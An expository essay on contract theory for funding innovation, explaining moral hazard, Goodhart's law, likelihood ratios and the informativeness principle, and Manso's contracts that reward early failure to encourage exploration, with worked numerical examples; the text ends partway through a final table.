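# Paying for Innovation by Milestones: Contracts on Imperfect Measures of Discovery

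## Why contracts for innovation pay on substitutes

A milestone payment falls due when a specified event happens, such as a prototype passing a test, a patent office granting a patent, or a drug candidate finishing a stage of clinical trials. Drug companies write such payments into their licences with small biotechnology firms, and governments and foundations use them in grants and prizes. The buyer wants something else, such as a drug that cures people, but pays on the event because an outsider can check whether it happened. When this substitution works is a question for contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements can steer people whose interests differ. Two of its founders, Bengt Holmström and Oliver Hart, shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics.

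### What the payer sees and what a court can establish

Contract theorists call the party who pays the *principal* and the party who does the work the *agent*. Here the principal will usually be a foundation or a company, and the agent a laboratory. The laboratory bears the cost of the work and gives up other projects to do it, while most of the benefit goes to the foundation. This difference of interest would hardly matter if the foundation could watch the laboratory's choices and pay for the right ones. Usually the foundation can't fully see those choices, so the laboratory may do what suits itself. Contract theorists call this incentive problem *moral hazard*.

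The hidden choice is usually called "effort", but in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word literally. In research, the hidden choice is often which method to use. A team can try the difficult experiment or rerun a familiar one, and the two look much the same from the outside.

A funder may also be unable to enforce a contract based on something it can see. Suppose a programme officer visits the laboratory every month and can tell that the team has lost interest. The loss of interest is *observable*, but the officer would struggle to prove it to a judge, so a clause that cut the grant "if the team loses interest" would be of little use. A fact is *verifiable* when a court or other third party can establish it, and a *milestone* is a verifiable event on which a payment depends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart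 and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to the prize, describes several obstacles to paying for the action itself. The principal may not see the action, the parties may be unable to describe it in advance, and a court may be unable to tell which action the agent took even if the principal saw it and the contract described it well.

### Why not pay for the effort, or for the discovery?

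The verifiable part of research effort tends to matter least. If a contract requires forty hours a week at the bench, the funder can check timesheets to see whether the laboratory complied. But the funder cannot easily require the team to spend those hours on the idea most likely to work, because nobody outside the team knows which idea that is.

Contracts that pay for the discovery itself can fail, even though the discovery is what the principal wants. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a researcher developing a new technology. It may be impossible to specify the innovation before the work starts, and a court may be unable to verify afterward how good the technology is or how it affected the principal's profit.

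Even goods much simpler than discoveries are hard to specify in a contract. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, and the parties cannot foresee which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the important one. Coal with more ash costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to dig, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. A funder has little hope of defining "a real discovery" in a contract if two firms with every reason to be careful can't define pure coal.

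The value of a discovery often becomes clear only years after the work, when others have built on it or failed to, and the laboratory has to pay wages in the meantime. Holmström points out that good incentive pay depends on late information where that information is valuable, so a funder has a case for holding some money back. But a laboratory that cannot borrow against a payment ten years away needs most of the money before anyone knows what the discovery is worth.

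A principal could avoid the measurement problem by letting the agent own the result. In the simplest version, the agent pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps everything the project yields, an arrangement the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares to a franchise. The agent then receives all the gains and bears all the costs, and so has no reason to choose badly. But the agent must be able to pay the fee and not be very averse to risk, and few laboratories meet both conditions. A researcher who owns an invention can also sell it to the principal afterwards, at a price that rises with its quality. This is a stronger incentive than a salary, but it also encourages the researcher to make something with many possible buyers rather than what this principal needs. A charity that intends to give a vaccine away may also not want the laboratory to own it.

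Heavy punishment is another solution in theory. The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that in some settings a principal can get very close to the ideal outcome by threatening an enormous penalty for results that would be highly unlikely if the agent had done the right thing. Real contracts do not work this way because laboratories have *limited liability*, meaning that payments have a floor and the principal cannot fine the agent, or can fine it only up to a set amount.

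That floor makes incentives expensive. Without it, a principal can combine a reward for success with a fine for failure, and set the two so that an agent who works about breaks even on average. With the floor, most or all of the incentive has to come from the reward. The reward must be large enough to make work worthwhile, and an agent will sometimes collect it by luck. So the agent can expect to earn more than the cost of the work plus the value of its next best option. Economists call the excess *rent*. Because of rent, paying on a milestone can cost the principal more than it is worth, even when the milestone is decent evidence of work.

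The principal can also pay a fixed sum instead of paying for results. Most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström notes, and firms direct them by other means, such as rules and the choice of tasks. A foundation has fewer of those means when it deals with an independent laboratory, which is one reason it uses milestones.

### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Any milestone is a *proxy*, a measure that someone uses in place of what they value. The best-known warning about proxies came from monetary policy.

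Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, whether the amount of money people held was predictably related to variables such as incomes and interest rates. It seemed to be, for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, and the Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down, while the one for M1 held. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that most developed countries had similar trouble in 1972–74, and that the relationship almost always broke down most emphatically for the measure the central bank had chosen.

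Goodhart made this point as a joke for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. His later entry on the phrase, *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He calls the line a throwaway there and says it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

Goodhart attributes much of what went wrong with £M3 to a change of regime that encouraged banks to compete for deposits, whereas critics blamed lax policy. Banks came to offer such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight away. This increased £M3 without any new spending. The borrowers wanted the interest margin and were not trying to fool the Bank, which shows that a measure can stop tracking its goal without anyone intending it.

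*Goodhart's law* adds that authorities who have set a target like to show that they met it, and may ignore it when the people they supervise manipulate the figures. A funder who has announced a programme is in much the same position.

The version most people quote is shorter and harsher. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on a chapter by Keith Hoskin from the year before. One of her examples was degree classes: the more everyone expects students to get an upper second, the less anyone can learn about a particular student from that result. More recently, *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI, describes academics who manage their publication portfolios and bend their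 research topics towards what they think journals want.

Strathern's claim is stronger than Goodhart's, since Goodhart says only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, while Strathern says that a measure stops being good. Read strictly, Strathern's sentence would rule out milestone contracts, but there is evidence against that reading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company that switched from fixed wages to pay per piece. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, about half because the average worker produced more and half because more productive people chose to work there. The count of finished pieces remained useful after it became a target. However, fitted glass is much easier to inspect than research, so the case offers only limited encouragement for milestone contracts.

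Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. The reward is for the wrong thing from the start, so this can go wrong without any relationship breaking down. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and can then sensibly reward one thing while hoping for another. A funder of drug research has a simpler defence, which is that it pays for the finished trial while hoping for the cure because it has no clause that would pay for the cure. Whether that is folly depends on how closely finishing trials correlates with finding cures once money is at stake.

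"Goodhart's law" has since become a label for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four, while conceding that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed:

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the cases where error happened to push the score up.
- Extremal: very high scores come from conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal as it used to.
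- Causal: the party relying on the measure intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link to the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, acts in a way that breaks the link.

### Noise, misalignment and gaming

Those four variants describe how a link breaks, but someone drafting a contract needs to know what is wrong with a proposed measure and so what might fix it. Most problems are noise, misalignment or gaming, and a measure can have any one of them without the others.

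*Noise* is variation in the measure that the agent does not control. Suppose an oil company's shareholders care only about profit and nobody manipulates the accounts. Profit is then exactly the right thing to measure, but it still rises and falls with the price of crude, so a manager paid a share of it earns more in some years than in others for the same work.

*Misalignment* is a gap between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that create value. Hart's coal mine is a pure case. Even if the scales are exact, and so are the tests for every impurity listed in the contract, the plant can get coal full of ash. The mine has delivered what the contract describes without cheating, because the contract doesn't list ash.

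*Gaming* means spending effort or resources to raise a measure without creating the value it is meant to show. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers. The bank could count new accounts exactly, and this business had been highly profitable for years, so the measure was precise and well aligned with what the bank wanted. But as the sales goals tightened, some managers began opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. These shell accounts earned Wells Fargo about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation.

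The distinction between misalignment and gaming is partly a matter of convention. In Holmström's model, the shell accounts are a second task that raises the measure without creating value, so gaming is a special case of misalignment. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies can differ. A misaligned measure misdirects even an honest agent, and the remedy is to measure something else. Gaming requires a deliberate step that takes time or money, and a principal can sometimes stop it by making that step harder or more expensive while keeping the same measure.

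The defects also become detectable at different times. Anyone with a few years of past data can estimate how noisy a measure is. The same data may reveal misalignment if someone compares the measure with the value it stands for. But they reveal very little about gaming, because nobody had a reason to game the measure before the contract existed. A milestone that has been an excellent indicator may therefore be untested as a basis for payment.

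### A laboratory that may or may not work

Suppose a foundation wants a discovery that a laboratory might make. The laboratory can choose whether to work on the project, which would cost it 10 (say, in thousands of dollars). If it works on the project, it reaches the milestone with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, it still reaches the milestone with probability 0.2, perhaps because an old result qualifies or the test is lenient.

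Both sides know these three numbers, and both sides and a court can see whether the laboratory reached the milestone. Only the laboratory knows whether it did the work. The milestone is noisy, since a laboratory that works misses it half the time and one that doesn't sometimes reaches it. The set-up does not yet include misalignment or gaming, but a laboratory may still reach the milestone without a real innovation, in which case the milestone is a *false positive*.

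A fixed grant gives the laboratory no financial reason to spend the 10, but a milestone payment may. The cost of that incentive to the foundation depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of success if the laboratory works divided by the probability of success if it does not.

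## Likelihood ratios: which milestones are evidence of effort

In the running example, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The foundation needs only this ratio and the cost of the work to calculate what it will pay, on average, to get the work done.

### The price of a single milestone

Assume for now that the foundation cannot fine the laboratory and that the laboratory is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about the average amount it receives, not how much that amount varies. The foundation should then pay a bonus b after a success and nothing after a failure, because failure is more likely when the laboratory hasn't worked.

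Write p_H for the probability of success if the laboratory works, p_L for the probability if it doesn't, and c for the cost of the work. A laboratory that works can expect p_H b − c, and one that doesn't can expect p_L b. So it has reason to work when

p_H b − c ≥ p_L b, which means b ≥ c/(p_H − p_L).

The smallest bonus that does the job is c/(p_H − p_L), or 10/0.3 = 33.3 in the example. The foundation pays it half the time, so its expected payment is 16.7. With ℓ = p_H/p_L for the likelihood ratio, the general formulas are:

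- expected payment = cℓ/(ℓ − 1)
- rent = c/(ℓ − 1)

The rent in the example is 6.7, which is also what the laboratory could expect if it did nothing (0.2 × 33.3 = 6.7). With a bonus for success, there is always some chance that an idle laboratory will be paid, so working has to leave the laboratory at least as well off as staying idle.

If the foundation could impose fines, it could take back the amount it pays beyond the cost of the work. A reward of 26.7 for success and a fine of 6.7 for failure are still 33.3 apart, so the laboratory has the same reason to work, but the average payment falls from 16.7 to 10. Without fines, the foundation would turn down work worth 14 to it because it would have to pay 16.7, even though the work costs less than 14.

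The expected payment rises steeply as ℓ approaches 1. For work that costs 10, the foundation would pay 110 on average at a ratio of 1.1, 20 at a ratio of 2, and 11.1 at a ratio of 10. Raising the ratio above 10 would therefore save little.

Now suppose there is a harder milestone, which the laboratory reaches with probability 0.1 if it works and 0.02 if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is 5, so reaching it is good evidence of work, even though a laboratory that works will miss it nine times out of ten. The bonus rises to 10/0.08 = 125, but the expected payment falls to 12.5. The payment falls because the harder milestone is *disproportionately* hard for an idle laboratory. If the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.08, the milestone would be just as rare for a laboratory that works, but the expected payment would be 50.

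In practice, p_L is hard to estimate. A funder can look up how often past grantees succeeded, but it has seldom watched a laboratory that it knew to be idle. If it underestimates p_L, it will set the bonus too low. For example, if p_L is really 0.3, a bonus of 33.3 raises the laboratory's expected pay by only 6.7 for work that costs 10, so the laboratory won't do the work.

### Caps and risk aversion

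Rewarding the harder milestone costs less on average but requires a bonus almost four times as large. If the foundation can pay at most 100, a bonus for the harder milestone alone cannot motivate the laboratory, because 0.08 × 100 is only 8, which is less than the laboratory's cost of working. The foundation could instead pay about 91 for the harder milestone and 9 for the easier one, which is just enough to motivate the laboratory, at an expected cost of 13.6.

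Risk aversion can reverse the ranking. Suppose the laboratory's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, so a payment four times as large is worth only twice as much to it. If the cost of work is measured on the same scale, the expected payment becomes p_H[c/(p_H − p_L)]². This is 5.6c² for the easier milestone and 15.6c² for the harder one, so the milestone with the better likelihood ratio now costs nearly three times as much. A small team that has to make payroll is probably closer to this case than to risk neutrality.

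### Holmström's condition

Most measures have more than two values. A test may produce a score, and the foundation could pay a different amount for each score. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström gives the rule for the best such contract when the agent is risk-averse, the principal is not, and the agent chooses between two actions, H (work) and L (don't). For every outcome x,

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

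Here s(x) is the payment after outcome x, and u is the agent's utility from money. The slope u′ is the utility the agent gets from one more dollar, so 1/u′ is what it costs the principal to raise the agent's utility by one unit. The probabilities of x when the agent works and when the agent does not are f_H(x) and f_L(x) (or densities, if x is continuous). The positive constant λ is how much more the principal would have to spend if the agent's outside offers improved by one unit of utility. The constant μ, also positive, is how much more it would have to spend if skipping the work became more attractive by one unit of utility.

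The condition comes from balancing the cost of a small change in the contract against its benefits. Suppose the principal slightly raises the agent's utility after outcome x. Each unit of utility takes 1/u′ in extra pay, and outcome x occurs with probability f_H(x) when the agent works, so the expected cost per unit is f_H(x)/u′. The change makes the contract more attractive to sign, which is worth λf_H(x). It also changes the reward for working by f_H(x) − f_L(x), which is worth μ[f_H(x) − f_L(x)]. At the best contract, the cost equals the sum of these two benefits, and dividing both sides by f_H(x) gives the condition.

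If an outcome is equally likely whether or not the agent works, the bracket is zero and the agent gets the same flat payment it would get if it needed no incentive. Pay is above that level for outcomes that work makes more likely and below it for those that work makes less likely. In the running example, the bracket is 0.6 after success and −0.6 after failure. For the harder milestone, it is 0.8 after success and −0.09 after failure, because nearly all agents fail whether or not they work, which makes failure weak evidence about effort.

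Holmström's original paper, *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), lets effort vary continuously and interprets the corresponding likelihood ratio as a benefit–cost ratio. The numerator measures how strongly a payment at x affects effort, and the denominator measures how often the principal has to make it. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, summarizes the resulting contract as attaching large payments to informative but rare outcomes.

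The value of x to the principal does not appear on the right-hand side. If the disease turns out to be twice as common as people thought, a cure is worth twice as much, but the payment needed to get the same work done doesn't change. The higher value matters only when the foundation decides whether to offer the contract.

The principal in this model knows the agent's costs and preferences, so it can work out in advance that the agent will accept the contract and work. If the agent fails, the principal knows it was bad luck but withholds the money anyway. Holmström calls it surprising that the best contract nevertheless looks like an exercise in statistical inference. It does because the payments have to make idleness unattractive before the agent chooses whether to work, and the principal can do this at the lowest cost by paying for outcomes that are relatively unlikely if the agent is idle.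 If the agent knew that it would be paid despite failing, it would have no reason to work, and failures would no longer be just bad luck.

### The informativeness principle

Suppose the foundation can send any result that reaches the original milestone to another team for replication. The result replicates with probability 0.9 if the laboratory worked and 0.3 if it didn't. The foundation now pays only if the laboratory reaches the milestone and the result replicates, which happens with probability 0.45 if the laboratory worked and 0.06 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio rises from 2.5 to 7.5.

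Suppose instead that the foundation tosses a coin after each success and pays only on heads. This also makes payment rarer, but it halves both probabilities, so the ratio stays at 2.5.

| Condition for payment | Probability if it works | Probability if it doesn't | ℓ | Bonus | Expected payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original milestone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Harder milestone | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 125 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
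| Original plus replication | 0.45 | 0.06 | 7.5 | 25.6 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Original plus coin toss | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

Replication lowers both the bonus and the expected payment, so it helps a risk-averse laboratory too. The coin toss has no benefit even under risk neutrality, and it doubles the expected payment under the square-root preferences above.

The general result is the *informativeness principle*, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979. Adding a signal y allows a better contract if and only if y provides information about the agent's action that x doesn't. It provides none when, among cases with the same x, each value of y is just as likely whether or not the agent worked. This is true of the coin but not of the replication test.

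Holmström's 1979 paper shows that even a very noisy signal can do more good than harm, although using it exposes the agent to more risk. The principal can make pay depend on the signal only slightly. For small changes in pay, the added risk does almost no harm, while the improvement in incentives is proportional to the change. So even casual supervision has some value if it is free. The principle doesn't establish how much value, which is a limitation once checking costs money.

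The formulas above fill that gap for the simple case of a risk-neutral laboratory. Replication cuts the expected payment by 5.1, and the foundation needs it only after a success, which happens half the time. The foundation should therefore be willing to spend up to about 10 on each replication. This limit is as high as the cost of the original work because so much of the 16.7 was rent.

Insurance provides the standard example of an uninformative signal. A householder can make a break-in less likely by fitting good locks, but suppose the locks have no effect on how much burglars take once they are inside. Then the size of the loss adds no evidence about the locks beyond the break-in itself. The best policy has a fixed deductible, which the householder pays after any break-in, and the insurer covers the rest. Similarly, if work determines whether a research team finds an active compound, and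 luck determines how potent it is, the funder should pay a flat sum for finding one.

Information about luck can also be valuable. In the 1979 paper, a repairman maintains a machine that sometimes breaks down because of a part he doesn't control. Knowing which part failed helps to interpret the breakdown, even though it isn't direct evidence of how hard he worked, and he should be paid more if the part wasn't his responsibility. Comparison with other laboratories can help in the same way. If five teams used the same batch of reagents and all five failed, the batch is a likely cause. Holmström warns, though, that judging people against each other gives them less reason to cooperate.

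### Where to set the pass mark

A milestone usually reduces a more detailed result, such as a test score or a series of measurements, to a pass or a fail. Holmström's 1979 paper shows that whenever a signal is valuable, some pass/fail version of it is valuable too, and suggests this as one reason simple two-outcome contracts are so common. It leaves open which results should count as a pass.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent who picks one of two ways to run a system, when the principal sees only noisy readings and can pay only two amounts. The best contract pays the higher amount when the likelihood ratio of the whole set of readings exceeds a cutoff. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that among tests equally likely to pass an idle agent, a likelihood-ratio test is the most likely to pass a working one. So the principal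 should reward readings that are good evidence that the agent worked, even when other readings look better or are worth more to it.

One simulation is of a wellness programme in which an insurer pays a customer to walk about 7,150 steps a day rather than 4,550, but sees only her weekly weight. Over a few weeks, random fluctuations in weight are much larger than the effect of walking. A very long period gives good evidence, but the customer puts little value on a payment so far away. Under the cheapest contract, the insurer waited 80 weeks and then paid $217 if the evidence passed the cutoff.

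To see how strict the cutoff should be, suppose a laboratory's score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and work raises the mean from 0 to 1. Work costs 10, as before, and the laboratory is risk-neutral.

| Pass mark | Passes if it works | Passes if it doesn't | ℓ | Bonus | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15.9% | 3.2 | 29 | 14.7 |
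| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 7.0 | 74 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 16.9 | 467 | 10.6 |

A stricter mark is always cheaper on average. Taken literally, the foundation should offer an astronomical prize for a nearly impossible score.

Mirrlees's 1975 result, published in 1999 as *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, applies the same argument to punishments. Suppose the foundation pays a flat wage but punishes the laboratory if its score falls below −2. A laboratory that works scores that badly about once in 740 attempts, and an idle one about once in 44. To make work worthwhile, the punishment has to be about 467 in units of the laboratory's utility, so a working laboratory's expected loss from undeserved punishment is 0.63. If the cutoff is −4 instead, the rates fall to about once in 3.5 million attempts for a working laboratory and once in 32,000 for an idle one. The punishment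 then has to be almost 320,000, but the expected loss falls to 0.09. As the cutoff falls further, this loss shrinks toward zero and the foundation approaches the ideal outcome.

This works because a score in the far tail of a normal distribution is overwhelming evidence about effort. Moving the mean by one standard deviation enormously changes the odds of such a score. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and limited liability is one reason. The scheme also depends on knowing the exact odds of events that nobody has observed, and on the agent influencing only the mean of the score. The same arithmetic favours the harder milestone in the running example, so if a very rare milestone looks cheap on paper, the funder should ask whether it trusts the estimate of p_L.

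### When more output is worse evidence

Under the normal distribution, a higher score is always better evidence of work. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Many standard distributions have it, but it can fail even when work reliably raises output.

Suppose a laboratory's yield of usable compounds depends partly on a supplier's raw material, which is equally likely to be good or bad. With bad material, a laboratory that works gets two compounds with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. With good material, it gets six with probability 0.8 and five with probability 0.2. For an idle laboratory, the probabilities are reversed in each case. Yields of two and six therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4, while yields of one and five have a ratio of 0.25. A contract based on these ratios would pay the laboratory for producing two compounds but not for producing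 five.

Nobody would sign such a contract, and it wouldn't work anyway, because a laboratory with five compounds could hide three of them. Holmström notes that economists often rule such contracts out by assuming that the agent can destroy output, so that pay must never fall as output rises. Even then, a milestone may not be evidence of effort. Working and idle laboratories both reach "at least five compounds" whenever the material is good, which is half the time, so this milestone has a ratio of 1 and gives no incentive. A milestone of six compounds has a ratio of 4. It is better to record the quality of the material and set a separate target for each case, which gives the same ratio with half the bonus.

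Which outcome has the best likelihood ratio also depends on what the agent would otherwise be doing. In Gustavo Manso's theory of contracts for innovation, even an early failure can be better evidence than a success.

### When good evidence cannot change the payment

*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that the informativeness principle fails when payments have a floor, although textbooks have presented it as one of the few fully general results about incentive contracts. A risk-neutral agent with limited liability should be paid only after the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. The agent already gets nothing after any other outcome, so bad news about its effort can't lower its pay and is worthless to the principal, however accurate.

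In one numerical example, output is high or low and there is an additional signal. When output is high, the likelihood ratio is 8/3 whatever the signal. When output is low, the ratio is 1/3 or 2/3 depending on the signal. The signal is therefore informative only when output is low, and the agent is paid nothing then anyway, so the best contract can ignore it. A second example reaches the same conclusion with a risk-averse agent, so the result comes from the floor on pay rather than the agent's attitude to risk.

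In this example, an audit helps the foundation only after a success. Suppose the foundation can inspect the laboratory's notebooks, and that they are in order with probability 0.8 if the laboratory worked and 0.4 if it didn't, whether or not it reached the milestone. After a success, good notebooks raise the likelihood ratio from 2.5 to 5, and the inspection cuts the expected payment from 16.7 to 12.5. After a failure, good notebooks give a ratio of only 0.4/0.32 = 1.25. This is below the 2.5 for a success without an inspection, so a risk-neutral laboratory should still receive nothing. Inspecting after a failure would be useful only if good notebooks were more than four times as likely from a laboratory that worked as from one that didn't.

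If a laboratory gets nothing when it fails, the foundation should generally spend its checking budget on successes, because a failure leaves no pay to cut. Holmström's 1979 paper mentions the opposite policy, investigating only bad outcomes, as a sensible way to save money. That is reasonable when a bad outcome still leaves some pay to cut.

The advice changes again if the principal can't pay out more than the project yields. Chaigneau and colleagues find that the agent then gets nothing if output is below some threshold and all of the output if it is above, provided that higher output is better evidence of effort. Extra information is useful only near the threshold, because at both extremes the payment is already at its limit. *How should performance signals affect contracts?* (2022), by the same three economists, examines how signals should move the threshold. Signs that the whole industry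 had a weak year, for instance, should lower it.

### Choosing between measures

The informativeness principle compares a measure with the same measure plus something extra. Funders often have to choose between two quite different measures, so they need a way to rank them. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia 2026) gives several rankings, because the right one depends on the agent's attitude to risk and the limits on payments.

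In Xia's main example, a firm wants a worker to steer a project toward one of two outcomes. One available measure always reports an outcome and is right 70 percent of the time. Another reports an outcome only half the time, but is right in 80 percent of those cases. The best likelihood ratio is 2.33 for the first measure and 4 for the second. With a risk-neutral worker and no fines, the firm's expected payment is 3.5 with the first and 2.67 with the second. With square-root preferences, the first is slightly cheaper, at 17.5 compared with 17.8. Replacing the second measure's missing reports with weak ones that are right 60 percent of the time lowers the payment from 17.8 to 15.5, because the firm can then spread the reward over two signals.

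Xia proves that when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, only the most extreme likelihood ratios matter, regardless of how often they occur. When the agent may be risk-averse, or the principal faces a cap on payments, frequency also matters and fewer measures can be ranked. A measure that ranks higher under this stricter comparison costs the principal no more than the lower-ranked one in every problem of the kind Xia studies.

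Even the stricter comparison differs slightly from the one statisticians use for decisions. David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that one source of information is better than a second for every possible decision only if the second is equivalent to a scrambled version of the first. Xia finds that the two comparisons agree when a project has only two possible outcomes, but that with more than two, some measures can be ranked for incentives but not for decisions. A principal providing incentives sets only one number after each signal, the payment, while someone making a decision may have many options and so may need finer distinctions.

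Rewarding effort and predicting value can require quite different milestones. A survey of how many people have the disease helps a funder decide whether to pay for the next trial, but it is no evidence of whether the laboratory worked, so it shouldn't affect the bonus. A well-kept notebook may be good evidence of work but reveal little about whether the drug will sell, or whether the work was the kind the funder wanted. If a foundation uses one milestone both to release a bonus and to decide on further funding, the milestone may be good for one purpose and mediocre for the other.

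It also matters who picks the measure. In *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023) assume that the agent picks it before the principal sets the pay. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds. It is certain to succeed if the laboratory does work costing 10, and succeeds with probability 0.2 if it doesn't. If the funder can pay on success itself, the likelihood ratio is 5, the bonus is 12.5 and the laboratory's rent is 2.5. If the laboratory can instead insist on an indicator that reports "success" for every real success and about 84 percent of failures, the ratio falls to 1.14 and the bonus needed to get the work done rises to 80. The laboratory's rent is then 70, and the funder keeps 20, the same as its expected return if it paid nothing and the laboratory didn't do the work.

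In this example the work still gets done, so the vague indicator moves money from the funder to the laboratory without destroying any value. The example assumes that the laboratory has complete control over the indicator, which few grantees have. But funders often ask applicants to propose their own milestones, and a lenient milestone may raise the price of the project as well as being easier to meet.

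## When failure is better evidence of exploration than success

So far, the foundation has worried only that the laboratory might do nothing. A foundation that wants a new method tried must also worry that the laboratory will work hard on an old one. The old method may well reach the milestone, so a test that catches idleness can miss this problem. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) adds this second temptation to the standard model and finds that the foundation should sometimes pay for an early failure and should not pay for an early success on its own.

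The model has two stages, each of which ends in success or failure. In each stage the laboratory privately chooses one of three actions:

- It can idle, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability p_0.
- It can use the known method, which costs c_1 and succeeds with probability p_1.
- It can use the new method, which costs c_2 and whose chance of success nobody knows. At the start, both sides put it at E[p2], or q for short. If the new method succeeds once, they raise the estimate to E[p2|S,2], or q_S.

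The new method initially looks worse than the known one but looks better after a success, so p_0 < q < p_1 < q_S. The laboratory *exploits* if it uses the known method in both stages. It *explores* if it tries the new method first, keeps it after a success, and returns to the known one after a failure. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the foundation cannot fine the laboratory.

Manso's example uses p_0 = 0.25, p_1 = 0.5, q = 0.3 and q_S = 0.7. Suppose also that either method costs the laboratory 10 per stage.

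### What an early success reveals

Suppose the foundation pays 40 for each success, which is the smallest bonus that makes the known method worth using (10/0.25). A laboratory that exploits expects one success over the two stages, so it earns 40 and spends 20. A laboratory that explores expects 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.86 successes, so it earns 34.4 and spends the same 20. The laboratory will therefore choose the known method.

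A bigger bonus for first-stage success would make this worse, because the laboratory would earn it half the time with the known method and only 30 percent of the time with the new one. The likelihood ratio of early success is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 for the new method against idling, which makes it weak evidence that the laboratory worked. Against the known method the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which makes early success fairly good evidence that the laboratory didn't explore.

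Pay for success doesn't always discourage exploration. If q is 0.45 and q_S is 0.8, a laboratory that explores expects 1.085 successes, and a bonus of 40 for each one is enough to make it explore. When the two methods cost the same, a risk-neutral laboratory with a flat bonus per success explores whenever exploring raises the expected number of successes. The conflict arises in two situations that are common in research, when the new method is harder for the laboratory and when much of the benefit comes after the contract ends or goes to someone else.

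### Radical and moderate exploration

Since early success is the wrong thing to reward, the foundation has two other candidates: two successes in a row, and an early failure. Manso calls exploration *radical* if

(1 − E[p2])/(1 − p1) ≥ E[p2]E[p2|S,2]/p1²

and *moderate* otherwise. The left side is the likelihood ratio of an early failure, comparing a laboratory that explores with one that exploits. The right side is the same ratio for two successes.

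With q = 0.3 and q_S = 0.7, the left side is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and the right side is 0.21/0.25 = 0.84, so exploration is radical and early failure is the stronger evidence of it. Two successes are more likely from the known method, so a larger prize for them would encourage the laboratory to choose exploitation. With q = 0.45 and q_S = 0.8, the left side is 1.1 and the right side is 1.44, so exploration is moderate and two successes are the better evidence of it.

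The foundation may not want radical exploration at all. In the first example, exploring lowers the expected number of successes from 1 to 0.86. The algebra implies that radical exploration can raise expected successes within the two stages only if the known method works more than half the time. Otherwise, the foundation would need to value what it learns beyond the contract to want exploration. Manso notes that exploration is worth more when there are more periods, or when a whole team can use what one member discovers.

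### The cheapest contract for exploration

The cheapest contract that makes the laboratory explore pays nothing for an early success, and still nothing if a failure follows. After an early failure, it offers the standard bonus for getting the laboratory to work with the known method:

w_FS = c_1/(p_1 − p_0).

It may also pay w_F for the early failure itself. This happens only if exploration is radical and the new method is costly enough to the laboratory compared with the known one. The condition is c_2/c_1 > β, where

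β = [qq_S − p_0p_1 + qp_1(q_S − p_0)] / [(1 + q)p_1(p_1 − p_0)].

When both conditions hold, the payment for failure is

w_F = p_1(1 + q)(c_2 − βc_1) / [q(q_S − p_1)].

If the cost ratio is below β, the known method is too expensive to tempt the laboratory, so the foundation only has to prevent idling. If the ratio is above β and exploration is moderate, the foundation increases the reward for two successes instead of paying for failure.

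The last payment, w_SS, comes after two successes. Whenever the contract pays for failure, and in both numerical examples here, it is

w_SS = [c_2 + q(c_2 − c_1) + (q − p_0)(w_F + p_1w_FS)] / (qq_S − p_0p_1).

In the radical example β is 0.94, so with equal costs the laboratory gets a small payment for failing. In the moderate example β is 1.98 and it gets none. The total payments are:

| Results of the two stages | Ratio, radical example | Total pay | Ratio, moderate example | Total pay |
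|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 1.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0 |
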